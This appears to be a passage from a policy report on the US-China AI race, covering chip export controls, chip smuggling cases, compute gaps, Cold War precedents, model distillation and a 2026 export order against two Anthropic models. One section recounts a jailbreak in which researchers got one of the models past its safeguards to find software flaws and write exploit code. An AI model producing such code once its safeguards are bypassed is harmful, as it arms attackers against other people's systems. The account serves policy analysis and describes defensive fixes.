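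Neither side can settle the question by experiment, but Fearon's case against a quick victory is stronger than Pimpale's case for one. Pimpale's argument depends on the leader inventing new weapons, building them in large numbers and trusting them in a kind of war nobody has fought before, all while the rival adapts. Fearon expects delays between having an idea and using it, because factories have to produce the weapons and armies have to learn to use them. His argument applies to an American lead as well as a Chinese one, so even with a two-year lead, Washington would find it hard to force China to give up anything it considered vital.

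Fearon accepts that, even with nuclear deterrence, AI could help a country take territory from a neighbour that has no nuclear weapons. He gives the example of China using better targeting to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. The United States could protect its missiles by moving and hiding them, but it would need time to prepare. A Chinese lead of a year or two could therefore matter a great deal in a war over Taiwan, even if it could never make it safe to invade the United States.

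## How withholding chips is meant to slow a rival, and how well it works

A lead in AI will last only if something slows the follower down. The United States has tried to slow its rivals mainly by withholding chips, because they are easier to withhold than anything else a developer needs. Researchers publish many of their methods, engineers change jobs, and anyone can copy a dataset, but an advanced chip is a physical object that only a handful of companies know how to make.

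### Why chips are the point of control

Nvidia designs most AI chips with American software, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon with lithography machines, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Most of the fast memory attached to the chips comes from South Korea. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea are all American allies or partners, and US rules also cover many foreign products made with American technology, so Washington can interrupt the supply at several stages.

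Chips also go out of date. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the speed of Nvidia's datacenter chips on the 16-bit calculations common in AI doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, the newest chips in five years would be about 11 times as fast as today's. A country that could buy only today's chips could compensate by using more of them, but it would need more electricity, buildings and networking equipment, and its engineers would have to divide the work among more machines. Controls therefore make compute scarcer and more expensive without making any particular model impossible to train.

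### The chip rules from 2022 to 2025

BIS decides whether to control a chip mainly by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the numbers processed

Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800 (990 × 16). It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise, but gets the same score (1,980 × 8). A chip therefore does not score higher just because it works with less precise numbers.

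In October 2022 BIS restricted chips that scored at least 4,800 and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100, with a score of about 5,000, met both conditions. Nvidia then made two chips for China, the A800 and H800, with slower connections but almost the same computing power for AI. Chinese companies stockpiled them and ordered more than $5 billion of Nvidia chips for 2023 and 2024, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of what Cold War export controls can teach about China.

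The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the condition on connection speed a year later, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. BIS wrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it aimed to limit China's ability to obtain technology that would modernise its military. It also began to measure "performance density", a chip's TPP divided by its area, so that companies could not escape the rule by replacing one powerful chip with several smaller ones. And it required licences for 43 more countries, some of which had suddenly begun trading far more chips.

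Nvidia again designed a chip to fall just under the export limits. The H20's total processing performance (TPP) is about 2,370, against a limit of 2,400, and its performance density is about 2.9, against a limit of 3.2. But TPP does not measure how fast a chip can read from its memory, which often determines how fast it can run a trained model, and the H20 has fast memory.

In December 2024 BIS extended its export controls to 24 types of chipmaking equipment and to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use. Until then, Chinese companies had been able to buy this memory in huge quantities.

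The Biden administration's last major step was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, with easier terms for some countries, and would also have controlled the parameters of some models. A summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, describes the aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious users while supplying those who accepted security conditions. Most of the rule would have applied from 15 May 2025. American companies and allied governments protested, and that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster notes that the administration did not fully establish what would replace it, which left companies unsure which parts of the earlier guidance still applied.

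### Smuggling and the Megaspeed affair

Officials call the movement of controlled goods to a forbidden user "diversion", and it usually goes through a third country. Chips suit smugglers because they are small and valuable. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* cites a 2024 newspaper investigation in which vendors at a Shenzhen market reported sales involving hundreds or thousands of restricted chips.

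The largest known criminal case involves Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Prosecutors charged a contractor, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, and two others with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026). Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to smuggle goods and obstruct justice. *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that the indictment dates the start of the scheme to around October 2023. BIS tightened its rules that month. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Supermicro's co-founder Wally Liaw denies the charges.

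If servers cost $40,000 per chip, $2.5 billion would buy about 62,000 chips. That would add substantially to the supply of a company training frontier models, while a military laboratory may need only a few dozen. But the $2.5 billion is the value of what prosecutors say the group conspired to divert, and the plea does not establish how much reached China.

The Megaspeed case has had larger political effects and is harder to judge. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) describes it, drawing partly on *New York Times* reporting. Three weeks after Washington blocked chip sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated, a holding company owned by Alice Huang transferred Singapore-based Megaspeed to a new Singaporean entity. Four days later, in November 2023, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. The company had no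 customers or experience running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. Yet it won a commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips. Suppliers needed no licence to sell to Megaspeed because it was, on paper, Singaporean.

Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers continued to supply it. One may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Rhodium Group also cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. The department added Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian entities to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, after the reports appeared.

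The case also drew attention to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who had a personal relationship with Alice Huang. US intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written submission to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, Huang (2026) denied ever giving her confidential information. He also wrote that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that to his knowledge Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them.

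Under questioning, Huang conceded to the committee's chairman, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled," according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). He said he had probably become aware of possible smuggling around 2025. But he did not say how many chips went to Megaspeed. McGuire considers that number the most important thing the hearings could have established.

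Without that number, nobody outside the investigation can say how much the affair helped China. It is also unclear how much of it was illegal. If Megaspeed was really a Singaporean company and kept the chips outside China, it could lawfully have rented them to Alibaba at the time. If it was a front for a Chinese company, its suppliers needed licences. The computers and the customer might be the same either way, so investigators have to find out who controlled the company. *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites a CSIS study in which American officials say that Chinese and Russian buyers can set up a shell company in days, and the CSIS researchers add that exposing one may take years.

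### Renting chips and buying them with a licence

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could use chips without smuggling them by renting them abroad, in Malaysia for example, and sending its data over the internet. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley traces this to a 2009 BIS opinion, repeated in 2014, that providing cloud computing was not an export because no controlled hardware or software changed hands. The opinion made sense when few people worried about the computation itself, but after 2022 it allowed Chinese companies to rent the chips that they could not buy.

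In April 2025 Washington stopped unlicensed exports of the H20 chip, then agreed to allow sales again in a deal under which China would resume licensing rare-earth exports. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* criticises both governments for using controls as leverage in negotiations, outside their proper purpose. A control traded away within months delays China little but still gives it a reason to develop its own supply.

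The more important change concerned the H200, which has the same computing power as the H100 and better memory. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a January 2026 rule carried out President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell it to approved Chinese customers. Officials previously presumed they would refuse such applications. They now consider each application on its merits if the chip scores below 21,000 for processing performance and its memory transfers less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the change was necessary for American leadership in AI, the same reason officials give for the restrictions.

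Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the B300, the best Nvidia chip available in the United States, with the best one China could legally buy. When China's best option changed from the H20 to the H200, the B300's advantage fell from 23.6 times to 3.54 times in TPP, and from 5.16 times to 2.57 times in TPP per dollar. These figures compare single chips, so they do not show how many H200s Washington will license or Chinese companies will buy. The H200 is only slightly more powerful than Huawei's Ascend 910C, the best Chinese chip in the comparison, but it matters to China because Nvidia can make far more chips than Huawei can.

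### What the November 2026 rule closes

The rule of 19 November 2026 deals mainly with renting compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued it, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists the uses of rented compute that worry the government, including cyber-espionage, "algorithmic theft", disinformation and the development of weapons of mass destruction.

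Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use advanced chips to provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or in Macau. Dividing the threshold by a chip's score gives the number of chips it allows:

| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Number equal to 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 2,400 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 760 |
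| B300 | 56,000 | 215 |

DeepSeek reportedly trained its model on a few thousand H800s, which are about as fast as H100s for AI training. A company limited to renting 760 H100s could still train a similar model, but it would take several times as long. That limit would be much more severe for a company training a frontier model.

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several linked to work as one. A Chinese company might therefore rent chips below the threshold in each of several unconnected centres. That could work well for running a finished model, because each centre can answer different users, but it would work badly for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly.

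The rule also covers changes of use. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents a large number to a Chinese company, the owner, the operator or another party to the change needs a licence. Centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain one, until 17 February 2027. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements "contestable".

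To curb smuggling, the rule adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American-headquartered companies that report their shipments. Suppliers would now need a licence to ship advanced chips to a company like Megaspeed in Singapore. BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and other consequences. It narrowed the ways foreign factories can show that a chip they make for a designer in a restricted country is not a controlled AI chip. This should make it harder for Chinese companies to use TSMC through intermediaries.

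Several gaps remain. Smugglers can move to a country that is not on the list. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a user sees, so a data centre has to know what its customer is doing with the chips. According to McGuire, Chinese companies can also buy advanced chips inside the United States without a licence, which is how Aivres could have obtained them. Licensed H200 sales can continue. Officials will decide even applications for rented compute on their merits, so a government that wanted to trade with China could approve many of them.

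### How far behind China is in compute

Rhodium Group has estimated how these choices would affect the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad. If President Trump made a deal that let Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud providers, the ratio would be six to one in 2027. It would be 12 to one if Washington instead enforced strict limits on rental and smuggling and withdrew the H200 licences.

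| American compute as a multiple of Chinese compute | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal with China | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

If American compute stays about the same, doubling the gap means halving Chinese companies' compute. Rhodium's estimate therefore implies that smuggling, foreign rental and licensed H200s would supply about half of Chinese compute in 2027 without stricter enforcement. That is a strong argument for stricter enforcement if the aim is to slow China soon.

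By 2030 much more depends on China's own factories. The gap is fivefold both if Washington makes a deal and Chinese chipmaking disappoints, and if Washington is strict and Chinese chipmaking does well. These scenarios depend on Rhodium's assumptions about production four years ahead. Rhodium thinks a muddled path between the two policies may be the most likely.

Current chip production favours the United States. Estimates cited by Del Sozzo and colleagues put Huawei's capacity at 5.3 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025, falling to 2.2 per cent in 2027. Huawei's output could still grow over those two years, and would rise by about two-thirds if Nvidia's quadrupled.

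Chinese chipmakers have fallen behind partly because they cannot buy EUV machines. The largest, SMIC, has used older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines to make 7-nanometre and even 5-nanometre chips, while TSMC has reached 3 nanometres (smaller numbers indicate newer manufacturing processes). SMIC also discards more of its chips as faulty. It stockpiled DUV machines after the United States announced its controls in 2022, before the Netherlands and Japan introduced theirs. McGuire expects Congress to pass the MATCH Act, which would ban sales to China of ASML's remaining advanced DUV machines. Such a ban could matter as much as any limit on chips, because Rhodium's 2030 figures depend so much on Chinese production.

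A gap in compute is easier to interpret as a delay. If Chinese compute multiplies by 2.5 each year, China would need about two years to reach an American total six times its own, and about two years and eight months to reach one 12 times its own. Strict enforcement would therefore add about nine months, or more if it also slowed the growth of Chinese compute.

The best Chinese models seem to be closer to the best American ones than that. In May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead at several months or more, and said tighter restrictions could extend it to 12 to 24 months by 2028. Chinese developers can learn from published research, distil American models and use scarce chips more efficiently. They can also use their best chips for training, leaving less computing power for customers. The shortage may therefore limit how many people can use Chinese models before it affects how good the models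 are.

Chinese developers have said that the shortage is real. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Such statements are useful, but a developer may make them to excuse a weaker product or to encourage Washington to ease the ban. Buyers' behaviour is better evidence, because people would not risk prison to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of servers if Chinese customers could easily get something as good at home.

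### What would have happened without controls

None of these figures measures the delay that controls have caused. To measure it, researchers would need to know how far China would have progressed if it had been free to buy chips since 2022, which they can't observe. If Chinese models are eight months behind, they might have been two months behind without controls, or they might still have been eight months behind, because American companies also spend more on AI and employ many of the best researchers.

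DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, relied on H800 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until late 2023. Many commentators concluded from R1's success that the controls had failed. It showed that the 2022 rule was badly designed and that DeepSeek's engineers were very good, but it was weak evidence about the tighter rules that followed. The effects of those rules grow as old chips wear out and new models need more compute.

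Defenders of export controls sometimes compare China's progress across industries. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* argues that China has made its greatest progress in sectors without export controls, which counts against the idea that controls drive Chinese innovation. But governments choose to control the technologies that are hardest to make, and China would probably have progressed more slowly in those even without controls.

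The same problem affects predictions. Even if Chinese models fall a year behind by 2028, critics could still attribute the gap to American investment, while defenders attribute it to the November rule. A sudden policy change that affected some Chinese companies and spared similar ones would give better evidence, but the main rules apply to the whole country.

### Whether controls speed up Chinese self-reliance

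Many critics accept that controls cause some delay but argue that China will use the time to stop needing foreign chips. In the CSIS report *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) concludes that controls can delay China's progress but "cannot secure lasting U.S. leadership". He recommends combining narrow restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation.

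The mechanism is mostly commercial. A Chinese chipmaker starts with an inferior product, which few customers want while Nvidia's chips are available. With few customers, the company earns little to spend on research and gets little practice fixing faults. A ban on Nvidia's chips pushes customers to buy Chinese ones instead. Chinese software developers then have to make their programs work on Chinese chips, which makes those chips more attractive to other buyers.

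Critics cite Huawei most often. When the United States cut it off from American technology in 2019, many observers expected it to collapse. Instead, it built mobile-network equipment with older chips, developed its own operating system, and in 2023 released a phone with a 7-nanometre chip made by SMIC. It has since been building a research centre for chipmaking equipment with about 30,000 employees, many recruited from leading foreign manufacturers.

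According to CSIS's *The End of Export Controls*, the United States tried to limit China's access to fast processors in the early 2000s, and one result was that China tried harder to build its own. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe how Britain banned exports of textile machinery and know-how during the Industrial Revolution but could not prevent American and European manufacturers from acquiring them. Neither example shows how long the restrictions worked, which is what matters if the aim is to delay a rival.

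Defenders reply that China had decided on self-reliance long before 2022. FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from a Washington think tank that supports controls, describes Xi Jinping's demand for technological self-reliance as long-standing party doctrine. The state was also already funding makers of chipmaking equipment. Naura, a leading Chinese supplier, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, and its competitor AMEC received an investment from the state's semiconductor fund in 2015. By this account, without controls China would have had the same subsidies as well as all the foreign chips and machines it wanted.

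The reply is right about the Chinese government's intentions, but it does not fully answer the critics, because subsidies cannot make private companies prefer an inferior chip. Controls can still speed up an effort that was already under way, but nobody has measured by how much, for the same reason that nobody has measured the delay.

The objection also applies much more to chips than to the machines that make them. Selling China an H200 takes a customer away from Huawei, but if SMIC can buy a lithography machine, Huawei can make more chips. Someone who worries mainly about Chinese self-reliance should therefore want strict controls on the machines, even if they favour selling chips.

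How much the acceleration matters also depends on timing. Suppose controls keep China a year behind until 2030 but give it an independent chip industry in 2033 instead of 2036. Someone who expects AI to transform the balance of power before 2030 would accept that trade-off, but someone who expects gradual change over decades would probably refuse it, because the United States would give up three years of influence over China's chip supply for a temporary lead.

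### What Cold War controls achieved

The longest effort to withhold technology from a rival power dates from the Cold War. From 1949 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan coordinated their restrictions on the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. The restrictions covered computers, telecommunications equipment, machine tools and other dual-use goods.

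CoCom probably slowed the Soviet armed forces. *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites the economist Philip Hanson, who concluded after a detailed study that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export controls, estimated that they had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. The controls would explain only part of that lead, and Mountain was judging his own programme.

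Theft and illegal sales reduced the benefit of export controls. By the early 1980s, the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had about 1,000 agents stealing foreign technology. The Pentagon calculated that Soviet acquisitions cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s to four to six years a decade later. Companies in allied countries also broke the rules. Japan's Toshiba and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba refused at first but agreed after learning that French companies were selling similar equipment.

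CoCom's lists also grew. In the 1980s American officials were still restricting personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. Jake Sullivan promised to avoid this with "a high fence" around "a small yard" of critical technologies, but the rules have expanded almost every year since 2022. Longer lists mean more applications for officials to process and more lost sales for allies, which gives those allies less reason to cooperate.

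The Soviet Union's greatest difficulty was using the technology it obtained. Factory managers had to meet production quotas, and installing a new process put the quota at risk. In one case, managers made British suppliers of chemical equipment expand the instruction "open valve A" to tell the operator to use both hands and turn the valve three times anticlockwise. Soviet engineers often copied a Western factory only after the West had moved on to something better.

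China is much better at using foreign technology than the Soviet Union was. Its companies face competition, sell to the world and have developed foreign technologies such as solar panels and batteries further than their inventors did. The Hoover Institution's *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China* disagrees in part, arguing that organisational problems similar to the Soviet Union's still hinder innovation and the spread of imported technology in China. That may be true of state-owned companies, but DeepSeek and Huawei show little sign of these problems.

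Allies also have more trade to lose than they did in the Cold War. Trade with the Soviet bloc never exceeded about a tenth of the CoCom members' total, while China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. CoCom's decisions applied to all its members at once, but Washington now negotiates with each government separately, which causes delays that Chinese companies use to stockpile.

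The comparison with CoCom is less discouraging when it comes to supply. The Soviet Union could make crude versions of most things that CoCom restricted, and many countries could supply machine tools. Only ASML has brought an EUV machine to market, so a single government can stop the sale of the most important item. Chip controls also may not need to last as long. CoCom had to hold together for 45 years, and its discipline weakened most after the first two decades. Its record is a better guide to controls that must last for a generation than to controls meant to protect a lead for a few years.

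## Cutting off access to AI models

Chip controls make it harder for a rival to build a good model. A government can also try to stop a rival from using existing ones. Some American AI companies have done this voluntarily, and in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to do it.

### How a model differs from a chip

An AI developer can keep a model on its own servers and still serve anyone with an account and an internet connection. It can close an account in seconds, whereas a chipmaker such as Nvidia loses control of a chip on delivery. Deciding which accounts to close is difficult because a popular model has hundreds of millions of users, while a chipmaker has a few large customers. The developer knows most of its users only by an email address and perhaps a payment card.

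An AI model is a file of parameters, also called weights. Even a very large model takes up only a few terabytes and fits on a portable drive. A thief who copies the file has the model for good, and the owner may not notice because the original is still there. A rival who cannot get the file can still imitate the model by collecting its answers and training another model on them.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things that export law might restrict: the weights, certain dangerous outputs, and any use of the running model. The weights fit the law best, since they are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive them, so restricting them would mainly affect the developer's own foreign employees. Restricting only dangerous outputs depends on filters that can recognise them. If officials don't trust the filters, they may want to restrict all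 use.

### Blocks by country and by owner

American developers decide where to offer their models. OpenAI does not serve Russia, for example, and Anthropic does not serve China. A Chinese company can get around a geographical rule by signing up through an office in Singapore. In September 2025, Anthropic therefore extended its ban to companies anywhere that are majority-owned by firms headquartered in restricted countries. Chhabra told the Senate that December that no other frontier developer had gone that far.

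Ownership is a better test than location because it is harder to change. In November 2026, the US government adopted a similar test for rented chips, based on where a customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. But a developer cannot demand company records as an investigator can, and the Megaspeed case shows that even investigators struggle to find out who controls a firm. A company that is 49 per cent owned by Chinese investors also passes Anthropic's test. If other developers check only location, a customer that Anthropic turns away can go to them.

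### How distillation works

In distillation, a "teacher" model answers a large number of questions and a "student" model trains on the answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller ones that are cheap to run. They can then use more than the teacher's text. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability, and the student can learn to match those probabilities by minimising:

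loss = −Σ (teacher's probability × logarithm of student's probability)

The sum covers every possible next token, and the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. An outsider usually sees only the finished text, so each answer gives them less information than the probabilities would. The student learns from this text much as it would from examples written by people, but the outsider doesn't have to pay experts to write them.

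American officials and companies have accused Chinese developers of distillation since DeepSeek's success in early 2025. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Newsday. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude through 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, Defense One (2026) reports. The same month, OpenAI told members of the House committee on China that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models.

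Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per account. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion, well under 1 per cent of the ten trillion or more that developers use in the first stage of training a frontier model. Distillation on this scale could not replace that stage, but it is more useful later, when developers teach a model to reason, write programs or use tools, because a fairly small number of good examples can make a large difference.

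The count also does not show how many of the exchanges were used for training. Anthropic has since said that DeepSeek and Moonshot forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude, so some of the traffic may have come from people who only wanted an answer.

### The White House memo and the bill in Congress

On 23 April 2026 the White House took up the companies' complaint. In a memo to government departments, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation, according to PBS News (2026). He named no companies. The administration promised to share information with American developers, help them detect distillation and look for ways to hold those responsible accountable, but the memo did not restrict anyone's access.

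Kratsios conceded that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", in a passage quoted by Asia Times. He was concerned that they let foreign companies offer cheap rival products. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* describes another concern in the memo, that the copies may lack the original's safeguards.

A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would require the government to assess such campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from a think tank that favours stronger action, recommends that the government also address the link with chips. A company that distils a model still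 needs chips to train the student model, so restrictions on distillation and on chips can reinforce each other.

### Theft, breach of terms or ordinary practice

The bill's title calls distillation "theft", and Chhabra told the Senate that Chinese developers were extracting "intellectual property and trade secrets". The complaint is understandable, because an American company spends heavily to make a model give good answers and a competitor uses those answers to catch up at a fraction of the cost.

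But the word doesn't fit well, because the developer still has its model and sells the answers to anyone who pays. American copyright law does not protect text that no human wrote. A developer's training methods may be trade secrets, but the answers it sends to customers are not secret. The developers have a better case for breach of contract, because their terms forbid customers from using the answers to train competing models. Opening thousands of accounts under false identities is also deceptive, whatever the customer does with them. Winning damages from a company in China would be difficult, which gives American developers a reason to ask their government for help.

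A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the distillation accusations as the basis for a new round of technology controls, driven by American unease about China's open-source models. Critics can also point out that distillation is a standard technique and that American developers trained their own models on books and websites without asking the authors. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The developers' own conduct weakens their moral complaint, but fraudulent accounts are still not ordinary practice, because a company that distils its own model, or one whose licence allows it, doesn't need to hide its identity.

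The security case doesn't depend on which label is right, since preventing distillation could slow Chinese developers even if distillation is legal. But the numbers of accounts and exchanges given in the accusations don't show how many months of work the Chinese companies saved.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at hacking. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations that defend computer networks. American and British government bodies reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank.

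Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to deny both models to all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note from another law firm, calls this the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. It also explains that nationality is hard to check because many people use a model through another company's sales software or programming tools, or through automated agents that send requests on their behalf. Even an American company with an American account may have foreign employees.

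The letter gave no details of the security concern. Sacks, who had by then left the White House, gave the fullest account of the government's reasons. According to his account, as reported by Rozenshtein, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that it could "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around its safeguards. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that the government used export controls reluctantly.

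The partner was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested, including the open-weight Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration.

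If Anthropic is right, withdrawing Fable 5 denied attackers very little. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and its tests covered only the flaws Amazon reported, not what a determined attacker might have achieved by developing the same method further. Amazon is also unlikely to have exaggerated its complaints, because it had money at stake in Anthropic's success.

The form of the order is harder to defend than the concern behind it. A way around the safeguards would be as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign spy, yet the order left Americans free to use the model. Anthropic closed that gap by switching the model off for everyone, which Commerce had not demanded. Rozenshtein also notes reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over the military use of its models,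 and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. All this gave outsiders reason to suspect that officials were also punishing the company, though it does not prove that they invented the security concern.

### Whether using a model is an export

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. It was an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence. BIS had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

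*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, examines the order's legal basis. The Commerce Department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but applied it to all foreign nationals, even civilians in countries such as Canada. Its letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The department also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and that law fits the order's breadth better.

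The essay's main objection is that neither authority establishes that using a model is an export. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export", as when an engineer in California gives a Chinese colleague the source code of a controlled program. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or source code. In 2016 BIS wrote that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

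Commerce could reply that distillation turns access into a release, because a rival with enough of a model's answers can reproduce part of it. *Harvard Law Review* counters with a comparison to ordinary software. Companies distribute programs as object code, which computers can run but people cannot easily read. A skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it, yet the rules exclude object code from deemed exports. This is a strong argument about what the rules now mean but a weaker one against changing them, because BIS could write a different rule for models if it thought distillation was a greater danger.

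Rozenshtein finds the government's position at least plausible. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helps someone build a hacking tool might qualify, and the user certainly receives that answer. But the letter restricted both models in full, including their help with recipes and homework. Rozenshtein also notes that in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to foreign remote access, which would probably have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

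The November 2026 rule on rented compute avoids this difficulty because it applies to the chips, and sending a chip abroad is clearly an export. No similar solution exists for a model that stays on servers in the United States.

A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government over the order on 23 June. The Commerce Department withdrew the order a week later, with the legal question unresolved.

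### How the order ended

The Commerce Department allowed Mythos 5 back first, although it had fewer safeguards. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick approved its release to "certain trusted partners" on 26 June. Woodward and Rogoyski add that he exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. This order makes sense if officials cared most about who used the technology, because they could vet a short list of organisations but not the public.

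On 30 June, 18 days after the order, Lutnick wrote that the two models no longer needed a licence. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier works in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

Anthropic promised to give government officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work towards a common, voluntary security standard for the industry. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale that would rate the severity of jailbreaks by how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, and how easy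 they are to find and use. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement (Cyber Security News, 2026).

These commitments cover testing and safeguards, and none of them bars foreigners from Fable 5. Commerce had used an export law to obtain something closer to a product-safety agreement. Anthropic had accepted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Rasser (2026) similarly argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that officials are left with emergency controls and private pressure because there is no standard process for judging such risks.

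Private pressure can be enough to restrict access to a model. While the order was in force, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request, although it was under no similar order.

### The control on model weights that nobody enforced

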